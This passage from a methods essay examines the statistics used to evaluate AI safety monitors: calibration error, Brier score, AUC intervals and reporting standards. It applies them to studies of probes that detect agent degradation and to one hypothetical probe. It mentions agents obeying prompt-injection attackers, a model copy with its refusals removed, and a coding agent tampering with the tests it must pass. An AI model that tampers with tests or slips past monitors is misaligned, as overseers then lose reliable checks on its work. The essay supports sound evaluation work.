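A formal test fixes in advance how large an error counts as evidence of miscalibration. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test on a debiased estimator and shows that squared-error ECE can be lower for a miscalibrated monitor than for a calibrated one. Suppose each bin holds five examples with a score of 0.80. If the monitor is calibrated, the average squared gap between the score and the fraction of unsafe examples is 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.032. If 90% of such examples are unsafe, the average is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.028. The miscalibrated monitor has the lower error because labels that are nearly all "unsafe" vary less by chance.

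T-Cal runs separate tests with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and reports miscalibration if any test detects it. To limit false findings, it divides the 5% significance level among the tests. For 200 examples, its formula gives 13 tests with up to 8,192 bins, each at a significance level of about 0.4%. With 8,192 bins, most would be empty or hold one example, and those bins would contribute nothing to the test.

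Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the critical value, but they recommend simulation because the formula can be very conservative. For a single test with 200 examples and ten bins, the formula gives a critical value of about 0.32 for the corrected error, compared with roughly 0.09 from the approximation used above for evenly spread scores. The simulation they recommend, consistency resampling, redraws the scores as well as the labels.

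T-Cal works best when a monitor's error changes direction many times, so that its scores alternate between too high and too low across their range. In the synthetic experiments, which used 2,000 to 10,000 examples, it missed such errors much less often than the older tests did. An ordinary probe in a small study is more likely to be steadily overconfident, and a simpler test may detect that just as well.

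Lee and colleagues note that a test that finds no miscalibration does not show that a model is calibrated. They add that people can treat the model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That advice is reasonable after a test on 10,000 examples but risky after one on 50.

### Intervals for the calibration error

A confidence interval for calibration error shows whether zero error is plausible and how large the error could be. The ordinary bootstrap, which creates many new test sets by sampling examples from the observed one with replacement, gives poor intervals for ECE. It treats the observed share of unsafe examples in each bin as the true share, so it counts chance gaps between scores and outcomes as real miscalibration, and the resampling then adds more chance variation.

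Applying the debiased estimator to each resampled set does not solve this, because the correction removes the noise added by resampling but not the noise in the original labels. In the bin with ten scores of 0.70 and six unsafe examples, the corrected squared error was −0.0167. Resampled versions of that bin have an average corrected value of 0.0100, the same as the original bin's uncorrected squared error.

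In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) derived an interval for the squared-error (ℓ₂) ECE that avoids resampling. They start from a debiased estimate and account for its random error shrinking in proportion to 1/n for a calibrated model but only 1/√n for a miscalibrated one. The interval never extends below zero and includes zero if the estimate is small enough.

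The researchers simulated 1,000 test sets of 100 examples for each of many levels of miscalibration. Their 90% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. Two other general methods were reliable but gave wider intervals.

Even a valid interval can be wide on a test set this small. The simulations with two classes used ten bins covering confidences from 0.5 to 1. With 100 examples, the interval includes zero whenever the corrected error is below about 0.10. This threshold is about 0.14 with 50 examples and about 0.05 with 500.

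The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the corrected error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. Sun and colleagues take the new interval to suggest that the model is calibrated, but it also includes an error of 8%, which could matter to a patient. The new interval shows only that the data do not establish miscalibration.

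### Measures that need no bins

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the ten requests it is 0.144, compared with 0.240 for a monitor that gives every request 0.40. Because it is a plain average over examples, a small test set makes it noisy but does not bias it. It mixes calibration with the ability to separate safe from unsafe examples, however. If q is the true probability for examples with score s, and π is the base rate, then

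expected Brier score = π(1 − π) − variance of q + average of (s − q)²

The first term reflects how unpredictable the labels are, the second reflects how well the scores separate them, and only the third measures calibration. Suppose one monitor gives half the examples 0.70 and half 0.30, and both probabilities are right. Another gives 0.90 and 0.10 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.21, although the first monitor is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 0.15 on every example. The second monitor separates the examples better, which offsets its overconfidence.

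Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the monitor assigned to the true label. Like the Brier score, it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it penalizes confident errors more. A safe example given a 0.999 probability of being unsafe adds 6.9 to the sum, which raises the average over 50 examples by 0.14. On a small test set, a single mislabelled example could therefore determine which of two monitors has the lower log loss. If a monitor assigns the true label a probability of exactly zero, the log loss is infinite.

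*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) uses the Brier score to measure whether recalibration helped. ECE is biased upward on small test sets, and the bias is greatest for well-calibrated models. This inflates the ECE after a successful recalibration more than the ECE before it, so the improvement looks too small. In the paper's experiments, the common estimators of calibration error changed with test set size and could substantially overestimate or underestimate improvements.

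Their remedy uses recalibration methods that never give two different scores the same new value, such as temperature scaling. These methods leave the first two terms of the Brier score unchanged, so any change in the expected Brier score comes from calibration. Moving the overconfident monitor's scores from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers its expected Brier score from 0.2100 to 0.1875. This drop of 0.0225 equals 0.15², the squared calibration error that recalibration removed.

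On 50 examples, that improvement would have a standard error of about 0.018, so it would often be impossible to distinguish from zero. On 200 examples, the standard error would fall to 0.009. The method removes the bias from the comparison, but the estimate is still imprecise when the sample is small.

Gruber and Buettner also use the Brier score as an upper limit on the squared calibration error, which cannot exceed the expected Brier score. The limit is close to the actual error only for very accurate models. For the ten requests, the Brier score is 0.144, so the estimated limit on the calibration error is its square root, 0.38, which is too high to be informative.

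A much simpler check compares the average score with the share of unsafe examples. The ten requests have an average score of 0.44, and 40% are unsafe, so the monitor overstates the risk by four percentage points on average. For a calibrated monitor with evenly spread scores, this difference falls within about ±11 points 95% of the time with 50 examples, ±6 with 200 and ±4 with 500. A small study can detect a monitor whose scores are much too high or too low overall. But the check misses overconfidence at both ends of the range, because scores that are too high near 1 and too low near 0 cancel out.

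A logistic recalibration fit can find that pattern. It estimates two numbers from the scores and labels:

log-odds of unsafe = intercept + slope × log( s / (1 − s) )

This is the same equation as Platt scaling, used here to diagnose a monitor rather than correct it. A calibrated monitor has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too close to 0 and 1. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a score of 95% corresponds to a true probability of about 81%, and a score of 5% to about 19%. With a slope of 1, an intercept below 0 means the monitor overstates the danger at every score.

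The slope for the ten requests is about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.7. For calibrated monitors with evenly spread scores, a 95% interval for the slope would be roughly ±0.6 with 50 examples, ±0.3 with 200 and ±0.2 with 500. So 50 examples can be enough to detect a slope of 0.2, but often wouldn't be enough to detect one of 0.7.

The fit fails if every unsafe example scores higher than every safe one, because the best slope is then infinite. This can easily happen when a good monitor is tested on a small set. The fit also assumes that miscalibration follows a smooth logistic shape. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a test based on the slope and intercept did badly on calibration errors that repeatedly changed direction.

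Clinical statisticians often also use a flexible calibration curve, which follows the data without assuming a logistic shape. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. Riley, Collins and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each model from the precision they need. For a safety monitor, the rule of thumb would mean at least 200 unsafe and 200 safe examples. Anthropic's test of auto mode had 52 real overeager actions, about a quarter of the unsafe examples needed. At a natural base rate of 1%, a test set would need about 20,000 examples to include 200 unsafe ones.

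### Whether to report ECE at all

One response to these problems is to report a corrected ECE with an interval, however small the test set. Another is to replace ECE with simpler measures when the test set is below some minimum size.

A corrected ECE estimate can reveal severe miscalibration even on a small test set, and omitting ECE whenever there are fewer than, say, 200 examples would hide such cases. A fixed minimum is also a poor guide to precision, because chance error depends on the scores and the base rate as well as the number of examples. An interval accounts for all three and shows readers how uncertain the estimate from a small test is.

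But readers tend to copy the estimate into a comparison table without its interval. A corrected ECE of zero from 50 examples would then look like excellent calibration, even though a monitor that is off by 10 points could easily produce it. Researchers can also choose among several estimators, bin types and numbers of bins, and the choice can change the result by more than the miscalibration they hope to measure. Intervals don't fully solve this, because the theory behind Sun and colleagues' interval assumes that the number of examples in every bin grows without limit. Their simulations at 100 examples are encouraging but cover only three kinds of data.

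For most monitors with 50 to 100 test examples, the reasons to leave out ECE are stronger than the reasons to report it. Comparing the average score with the observed share of positives is easier to interpret, and the calibration slope shows whether the scores are too extreme. Neither measure depends on bins, and both have standard confidence intervals. If the scores and labels are public, anyone can calculate a corrected ECE later or pool the data with other studies. However, a team that wants others to use its scores as probabilities can't leave out ECE for these reasons. It has to show how wrong those probabilities might be, and it needs more examples if the interval is too wide to support the intended use.

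## A probe trained on 35 examples: what a feasibility study can claim

AI agents that work through a problem in many steps sometimes repeat themselves, drift off the task or get stuck. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) tested two monitors that insert guidance into the agent's context when they detect these problems. They describe the work as a feasibility study. Its best-known result will probably be an AUC of 0.840, which comes from 35 examples.

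The agent is Gemma 4 E4B, a small open language model. One monitor is the same model acting as a judge. Every second step, it reads the three most recent steps and labels the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, which adds about 11% to the running time. The other monitor is a probe that reads the agent's activations, averaged over the last ten tokens of a step. The agent has already computed these activations, so the probe adds no measurable time. The probe intervenes when its score passes 0.55.

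Khan and Khan labelled the probe's training examples by running the judge at every step and treating its verdicts as the truth. They merged the verdicts "looping", "drifting" and "stuck" into "degraded", which gave them 10 degraded steps and 25 on-track ones. They then trained a separate probe at each of four layers and compared the probes by cross-validation. This method splits the examples into groups called folds, trains on all but one fold, scores the fold left out, and repeats until every fold has been scored.

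| Layer | AUC on the training examples | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| 34 | 1.000 | 0.720 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

The perfect training AUCs are not evidence that the probes work, because each probe has 2,560 inputs and could separate 35 examples under almost any labelling, including a random one.

Khan and Khan report no interval for the AUC, no calibration results, and no detection or false-alarm rate at the threshold of 0.55. The missing rates are surprising because Khan and Khan define a loss that penalises missed degradation more than needless interruptions. With ten degraded steps, the detection rate would have been imprecise (catching eight of ten gives a 95% interval of 49% to 94%), but the two rates could still have exposed a badly placed threshold. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues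 (2026) tested a blood test for sepsis that had an AUC of 0.730 for distinguishing septic patients from other intensive-care patients. At its fixed threshold of 0.5, it classified 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic.

The probe's scores are also unlikely to be accurate probabilities, because Khan and Khan weighted the two classes equally in training, as if they were equally common. Even if the scores were accurate when half of all steps were degraded, a score of 0.55 would correspond to a probability of about 33% when 10 steps in 35 are degraded.

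### Labels from the agent's own model

The AUC of 0.840 measures how well the probe predicts the judge's verdicts, which may differ from how well it detects degradation. Let a be the share of "degraded" labels that are wrong and b the share of "on track" labels that are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) · (1 − a − b)

If two labels in each class are wrong, a is 0.2 and b is 0.08, so a measured AUC of 0.84 would imply a true AUC of about 0.97. Unrelated labelling mistakes therefore make a probe look worse than it is.

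But the judge's mistakes may well be related to the probe's scores, because both depend on the same model. Suppose the judge wrongly labels any long list of examples as looping, and the activations encode that the agent is writing a list. The probe can then learn the judge's mistake, which will raise its measured AUC.

Small models can be poor judges. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared grades that models of several sizes gave to transcripts of safety tests with GPT-5's grades. A judge with 4 billion parameters, about the size of Gemma 4 E4B, gave a low-severity or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high. The figure was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters. The study used different models, a different task and GPT-5's grades as the reference, so the 44% can't be applied to looping agents. It is still a good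 reason to check the labels, and a person could probably label 35 steps in an afternoon.

The 35 steps also came from only a few tasks, since Khan and Khan ran the agent for eight steps on each. If most of the degraded steps came from one task, such as the liar paradox, a probe could score well by recognising the topic. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping all the steps from a task in the same fold, but Khan and Khan do not mention doing so. They do acknowledge that the training and evaluation tasks in the later run came from the same set.

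### An interval for the AUC

The 10 degraded and 25 on-track steps make 250 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each degraded step appears in 25 pairs and each on-track step in 10, so one unusual degraded step can put 25 pairs in the wrong order.

Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, give the standard variance formula, which allows for this. For an AUC of A with m positives and n negatives,

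variance = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (mn)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. Researchers with the raw scores can estimate both. Readers who have only the AUC and the class counts can use an approximation by Hanley and McNeil:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

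For the Companion probe, Q₁ is 0.724, Q₂ is 0.767 and A² is 0.706. The variance is (0.134 + 0.167 + 1.473) / 250 = 0.0071, which gives a standard error of 0.084.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.67 to slightly above 1, which is impossible. Calculating the interval on the log-odds (logit) scale and converting back avoids this:

ln( A / (1 − A) ) ± 1.96 · standard error / ( A(1 − A) )

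On the logit scale, the interval is 1.66 ± 1.23, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.61 and 0.95. The probe might be nearly useless at predicting the judge's verdicts or very good at it. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found in simulations that logit intervals were accurate with as few as 63 examples in total when the variance was estimated from the raw scores. The Companion set is about half that size, so its interval is rougher.

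The smaller class largely determines the width. In the calculation above, 83% of the variance comes from the last term, which is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/m and hardly changes when n grows. The table shows how the width would change with other class counts at the same AUC.

| Degraded | On track | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.084 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.079 | 0.62 to 0.94 |
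| 20 | 25 | 0.063 | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

Ten more degraded steps would help far more than 225 more on-track ones.

Cortes and Mohri warn that the Hanley-McNeil approximation assumes a shape for the score distributions that real scores often don't have. Whatever the shape, the variance cannot exceed A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class. It reaches this limit if every degraded step scores either above all the on-track steps or below all of them. The AUC is then the proportion of degraded steps that score above the on-track steps, and the on-track steps add no information. For the Companion probe, the limit gives a standard error of 0.116 and an interval from 0.49 to 0.97, which just includes chance (0.5).

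Bootstrapping the 35 examples would not necessarily give a more reliable confidence interval. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, simulated credit scores with a known AUC of 0.716, using 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted. With 15 or fewer defaulters, every type of 95% interval he tested missed the true AUC too often, and bootstrap intervals missed it more often than those based on the normal approximation. He ran only 100 simulations for each sample size, so the exact rates are uncertain.

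### Choosing the best of four layers

Khan and Khan picked layer 28 because it had the highest cross-validated AUC, and reported that same AUC as the result. A layer can score highest partly by luck, so the selected layer's AUC is too high on average.

If all four layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest AUC would exceed the true one by about 1.03 standard errors, or 0.09. The errors do overlap, because the same 35 steps test every layer. With a correlation of ρ between them,

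expected excess ≈ 1.03 · standard error · √(1 − ρ)

which is 0.06 at a correlation of 0.5. If one layer really were much better than the others, the excess would be smaller. The average over the four layers is 0.765.

Layer 28's lead over layer 20, the next-best layer, may be only three pairs. Khan and Khan don't give the number of folds, but five would explain why all four AUCs are multiples of 0.02. Each fold would contain two degraded and five on-track steps, which make ten pairs, so the five folds would give 50. Layer 28 would have ordered 42 of them correctly, compared with 39 for layer 20.

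Nested cross-validation removes this optimistic bias. For each outer fold, researchers choose the layer by cross-validating within the remaining data, then score the held-out fold. With ten degraded steps, each inner fold would contain only one or two of them, so the choice of layer would be close to random, but the resulting AUC would be a fair estimate of the whole procedure's performance. Choosing one layer in advance would be simpler.

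Intervals should also account for the selection of features and settings. Kolev and colleagues first resampled only the finished predictions of their sepsis test for 284 people, which gave an interval of 0.996 to 1.000. When they repeated the choice of genes and settings in every resample, the interval widened to 0.991 to 1.000.

Selection among four layers is still unlikely to explain the whole result. With no signal, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.11 around 0.5, so 0.84 is three standard errors above chance. If the steps were independent, the best of four useless layers would reach 0.84 less than about 1% of the time. A permutation test would be a better check. Kolev and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times, repeated the selection and fitting each time, and never matched the perfect AUC they had obtained on a separate group of patients. Doing the same with 35 examples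 and four layers would take very little computing. The shuffling would also need to account for the grouping of steps into tasks, for instance by shuffling within each task. Otherwise, the result could reflect topic recognition rather than degradation.

### A run in which the AUC was undefined

A later run produced 32 labelled steps, of which only three were degraded. A fold without a degraded step has no pairs to compare, so its AUC is 0/0. This made the average over folds undefined too, and Khan and Khan report it as undefined, along with the class counts. That is much better than substituting 0.5 or leaving out the run.

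They could have pooled the predictions from all the folds, which would have given 87 pairs, but the result would have been almost useless because even an AUC of 0.84 would have had an interval from 0.38 to 0.98. Pooling can also distort an AUC, because each fold's model has its own scale. In the sepsis study, the cross-validated AUC was 0.730 when averaged over folds and 0.632 when Kolev and colleagues pooled the raw probabilities.

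The undefined AUC matters more because the abstract also gives a mean effect size of +0.471 for the probe. This is the improvement in the quality of the agent's work, in standard deviations, averaged over six tasks. It comes from the later run, so it appears to belong to the probe trained on three degraded steps, not the one with the AUC of 0.840. Nobody has measured how well the later run's probe ranks steps.

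The effect is also very uncertain. The agent's own model graded the work, and each condition had three runs. The six effects were +2.04, +0.87, +0.73, 0, 0 and −0.82, and their mean is 0.16 without the largest.

### Perfect separation with ten runs per group

Gautam and colleagues compared groups of a similar size but often found perfect separation. They were validating SimpleAudit, which scores a language model's safety by having a second model question it and a third grade the transcripts. They ran it ten times on a safety-trained model and ten times on a copy altered to remove its refusals. The AUC here is the chance that a run on the original model scores higher than a run on the altered copy.

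Five of the twelve reported combinations of models had an AUC of 1.000 with a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000. An interval with no width appears to rule out any error, but twenty runs are too few to do that.

If all ten original runs outscored all ten altered ones, every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1.000, because it consists of copies of those same runs. If the safety-trained model produces a low-scoring run once in twenty tries, ten runs will include none about 60% of the time, and resampling cannot add one. One such run did appear in another combination, where the AUC was 0.980, with an interval of 0.920 to 1.000.

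The variance formulas fail in the same way. When A is 1, the log-odds are infinite, and Q₁, Q₂ and A² are all 1, so the standard error is zero.

A safe bound comes from using each run only once. Pair each of the ten original runs with a different altered run, in any order chosen without looking at the scores. The ten comparisons are independent, and each comes out right with a probability equal to the true AUC, so the reasoning behind the rule of three applies. Setting AUC¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives

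AUC ≥ 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74

with 95% confidence. Kolev and colleagues use the same kind of bound for a perfect AUC on 28 patients and 25 healthy people. The smaller group allows 25 separate pairs, so their lower limit is 0.887. They reject the tempting alternative of treating all 700 possible pairs as independent, which would have given 0.995 to 1.000.

The lower bound of 0.74 is conservative because it leaves out most of the comparisons. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a true AUC of 0.90 would produce perfect separation in only about 5% of such tests, so the lower bound would be about 0.90. Ten runs are too few to check that assumption.

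Both limits apply only to further runs of the same two models on the same eight scenarios. More runs would not show whether the tool separates other safe and unsafe models, and the study has only three such pairs, one for each model size. Gautam and colleagues use the separation to show that their tool responds to a known difference in safety, and they claim little more. An AUC of 0.74 would still support that claim, so the interval of 1.000 to 1.000 overstates the precision but doesn't undermine their conclusion.

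### From the abstract to the limitations

How readers interpret the AUC of 0.840 will depend on how far they get into the Companion paper.

| Part of the paper | What it contains about the probe |
|---|---|
| Abstract | AUC of 0.840 on a "small proxy-labeled dataset"; a feasibility study, not a definitive validation |
| Scope statement | 35 examples; a proof of concept, not ready for production |
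| Methods | 10 degraded and 25 on-track steps; too few to generalise from |
| Results | Best of four layers; AUC undefined in the later run |
| Limitations | Best result from a small earlier run; not enough for claims about deployment |
| Conclusion | AUC of 0.840 again; performance on new tasks and models unproven |

Khan and Khan report every number needed to calculate the interval, and they disclose the failed run, the model-made labels and the overlap between training and evaluation tasks. They also put a warning in the abstract rather than leaving all the caveats to the end. Many early studies give readers less information.

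Even so, readers can't tell from caveats such as "small" and "preliminary" that the AUC could be 0.61. Someone who copies 0.840 into a table of monitors will probably omit the caveats, and the probe will then look better than one with an AUC of 0.80 on 2,000 examples. Even a short abstract has room for one line such as "AUC 0.84 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.95; 10 degraded and 25 on-track steps; best of four layers)".

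General caveats also don't correct specific errors. The abstract's main finding is that the benefit depends on the type of task, and in the discussion Khan and Khan advise against using a companion on structured tasks, such as designing an algorithm, because it "causes harm". The probe's results by task don't support this. Its effects on the two structured tasks were 0 and +0.73, so their mean is +0.37, but the summary table gives it as 0. The probe did harm on only one task, which Khan and Khan had classed as prone to loops, the type for which they recommend considering a companion.

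The study can claim that a probe on this model's activations probably predicts the same model's verdicts better than chance on a handful of familiar tasks, and that the probe takes little enough compute to be worth testing properly. It does not show that the probe detects degraded reasoning, or that its alarms would be right often enough to help.

Khan and Khan plan to collect at least 200 examples of each class, which would be enough for a useful AUC estimate. According to *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, a test with 412 examples split equally has an 80% chance of putting the lower confidence limit above 0.85 if the true AUC is 0.90. But 400 more verdicts from the same judge on the same tasks would only give a more precise estimate of how well the probe predicts that judge's verdicts. The next study also needs labels from people or an independent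 model, and whole tasks held out of the probe's training.

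## Reporting rules for early studies, applied to a monitor tested on 60 examples

Medical researchers have had written rules for reporting small preliminary trials since 2016. Many of these rules apply to tests of AI monitors with little change, although nobody running such a test is required to follow them. Following one of them would have meant reporting an uncertainty interval with the Companion probe's AUC of 0.840.

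### What the medical guidelines ask for

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended it in *CONSORT 2010 statement* to pilot and feasibility trials, which prepare for a full trial. They define a feasibility study as one that researchers use to find out whether they can and should run the full trial, and how. The extension formally covers only randomised trials, though they expect much of it to suit other early studies.

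Several of its 26 items are useful for an early test of a monitor:

- State what the study is meant to find out about feasibility.
- Report any criteria, fixed in advance, for deciding whether to go further.
- Give a reason for the sample size.
- Report changes to the methods after the study began, with reasons.
- Report losses and exclusions, with reasons.
- Give the number of cases behind each result, and an interval for each estimate.
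- Explain what the results imply for the larger study.

The UK's National Institute for Health Research requires the pilot studies it considers to have criteria for going on to a full trial. Eldridge and colleagues give the example of a trial that trained family doctors to decide about antibiotics together with their patients. The researchers had wanted at least 50% of the practices they contacted to take part, but only 24% did. They concluded that they should change the protocol and that the full trial might still be feasible.

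Eldridge and colleagues also warn that a small study can miss a strict cut-off by chance. For instance, if a monitor must catch at least 14 of 20 unsafe examples, one that truly catches 70% would fail about 39% of the time. A "traffic light" system reduces this problem by using two cut-offs. Results above the higher one mean go ahead, results below the lower one mean stop, and results in between mean the study might be feasible with changes.

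A study should justify its sample size with more than intuition. One trial in the guideline aimed for 120 participants because the researchers felt that would be enough. Eldridge and colleagues would have preferred a calculation based on how precisely the trial needed to estimate its rates, although they accept that the resulting sample sizes can be hard to reach.

Readers can use counts to calculate intervals that a paper leaves out. A study of a new heart stent reported success in 30 of 30 procedures and 29 of 31 attempts to implant the device. From these counts, Eldridge and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals of 89% to 100% and 80% to 98%.

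The guideline advises against formal tests of whether a treatment works, because a pilot trial is usually too small for them. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* lists missing feasibility objectives and too much hypothesis testing among the common faults of pilot studies. It adds that some researchers call a study a "pilot" just because the sample was small, with no clear plan for a larger study.

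Guidelines for diagnostic tests are a closer match in subject, because studies of those tests also compare a score or result with the truth. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the STARD 2015 guideline to AI. STARD-AI has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol mapped to it.

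Researchers following the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist describe the test's intended use and how it would fit into a workflow. For a monitor, they would explain whether an alarm blocks an action or sends it to a person, because this largely determines how many false alarms are acceptable. Under STARD 2015, researchers also report where a test's threshold came from and whether they chose it in advance.

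TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for prediction models. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends it for reporting how researchers developed and internally validated a model, and STARD 2015 for comparing the accuracy of tests. A paper on a new probe usually does some of both, so it should describe how the researchers trained the probe, how they chose among its versions, and how well the final version performed.

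### What does not carry over from medicine

Testing a monitor on stored transcripts involves no patients or treatments, so the items on consent, random allocation and placebos don't apply. Random allocation would matter in a study of whether a monitor's alarms improve an agent's work, because that study would compare runs with and without the monitor.

Blinding is still useful, but here it means hiding the monitor's scores from the people who label the transcripts, because the scores might influence how they judge unclear cases.

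STARD includes an item on the time between the test and the reference diagnosis, because a patient's condition can change. A stored transcript does not change, so this interval is less useful to report for a monitor than the exact version of the monitored model, which might change.

The advice against claiming effectiveness applies differently to monitors. A pilot trial can avoid estimating a treatment's effect, but an early monitor study has to estimate detection and false-alarm rates because it was set up to measure them. It should avoid claiming that the same rates will hold in deployment or that the alarms will prevent harm.

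The CONSORT extension also treats subgroup analyses as not applicable to pilot trials. For monitors, though, splitting the false alarms by type of safe example takes almost no work and can show that the monitor has learned the wrong thing. The groups will be small, so researchers should present the split as exploratory.

### Three papers with good reporting

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports four kinds of measure for the same monitor, a probe that predicts when irrelevant details will reduce a language model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem. Each problem has four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A problem counts as "sensitive" if changing the detail can lower the model's probability for the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more.

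They registered this cut-off before training any probe. They also report results for other cut-offs, one of which gives a higher AUC, so they did not pick the cut-off that made the probe look best.

The main comparison is with a classifier based on token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. The test set has 70 sensitive and 65 stable problems.

| Monitor | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Misses at a 10% false-alarm rate |
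|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64.3% |

The probe has the better AUC and Brier score, but token entropy misses fewer sensitive problems at a 10% false-alarm rate. Reporting only AUC and Brier score would have hidden this from readers who want to use a monitor as an alarm. However, the probe misses only five more of the 70 problems than token entropy does (50 against 45), and the 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the test can't establish which monitor is better.

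The ECE column is even less informative. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an average ECE of about 0.085 on 135 examples, by the formula for chance error given earlier. The probe's ECE was 0.093 in another run, and this difference between runs is almost as large as the difference in ECE between the probe and token entropy.

The pre-registered threshold determines only which problems count as sensitive. The alarm threshold for the last column is the one that flags 10% of the stable problems in the test set, so the miss rates are points on the ROC curve. Readers could easily assume that "pre-registered threshold" also refers to the alarm threshold, so a report should state which threshold its authors fixed in advance. Mishra and colleagues disclose that the AUC of 0.760 comes from the best of 28 layers and that they did not adjust its interval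 for this selection.

Grading the evidence is also good practice. Gao's three levels, described earlier, rank claims about a probe, while *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) ranks the experiments behind the claims and limits each claim to what its experiment can support.

| Type of evidence | What Sinha accepts it as |
|---|---|
| Mock data | A check that the software works |
| A real model on synthetic cases | Help with debugging and comparing designs |
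| Replays of AgentDojo attacks | Evidence about recorded cases, not live behaviour |
| Replays with the exact original prompt | Stronger evidence of the same kind |
| An unsafe action inserted by the researcher | A check that the measurement of early warning works |
| An unsafe action generated by the monitored model | The strongest evidence in the paper |

On replays, a probe separated attacked cases from clean ones with an AUC of 0.999. When the model chose its own actions, a probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others had an AUC of only 0.736. The second probe had mostly learned to detect attacks. It raised an early alarm in all 141 cases where the agent later obeyed the attacker, but also in all 99 where the agent was attacked and did not obey.

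Sinha also lists earlier results that did not hold up. The probe raised no false alarms on the clean cases in an initial set of 60, but it flagged 18 of the 40 clean cases in the full set of 280. The probe was retrained on more data for the full audit, so the two results don't come from exactly the same monitor, but the difference is a useful warning about finding no false alarms in a small test.

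The third paper, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), explains what its intervals leave out. It tested eight language models as monitors of another model's reasoning. The monitors looked for errors in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Telling them the correct final answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of error-free solutions that a monitor passes.

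The improvement did not extend to the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. On these, the mean detection rate changed by −8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0. The researchers write that this is no evidence of an improvement but does not establish a decline either.

Each question had three solutions, so they calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. They explain that the intervals account for the choice of questions and "carry no implication about how a further monitor would behave". They had picked the eight monitors themselves, and a ninth could behave quite differently even if the intervals were very narrow.

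Yeadon and colleagues report missing results just as openly. In a follow-up experiment, they told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, which cut the flagged share of these faulty solutions by 65.9 percentage points. They also gave the monitors error-free solutions along with a wrong answer labeled as correct. The monitor Fable 5 returned a usable verdict for only 38 of the 50 error-free solutions because some of its outputs ran out of space. The researchers report the counts and repeat the analysis without Fable 5, which changes the drop from 65.9 points to 63.8. They also separate the three comparisons they had chosen in advance from the two they added after seeing the results.

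### A report on 20 unsafe and 40 safe examples

Suppose a team trains a probe to detect when a coding agent tampers with the tests its code is supposed to pass. The probe and its results are invented. The team's report could describe the design in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | To find out whether the probe is good enough to justify a larger test |
| Intended use | An alarm sends the transcript to a person for review |
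| Criteria fixed in advance | Go ahead if the probe catches at least 12 of 20 and flags at most 4 of 40. Stop if it catches fewer than 8 or flags more than 8. Otherwise, revise it and test it on new transcripts |
| Reason for 20 unsafe examples | A probe that truly catches 80% would reach 12 catches 99% of the time, and one that truly catches 40% would do so 6% of the time |
| Source of the examples | One transcript from each of 60 tasks. All 20 unsafe transcripts and 20 of the safe ones come from tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. The other 20 safe ones come from ordinary tasks |
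| Labels | Two people read the code changes without seeing the probe's scores |
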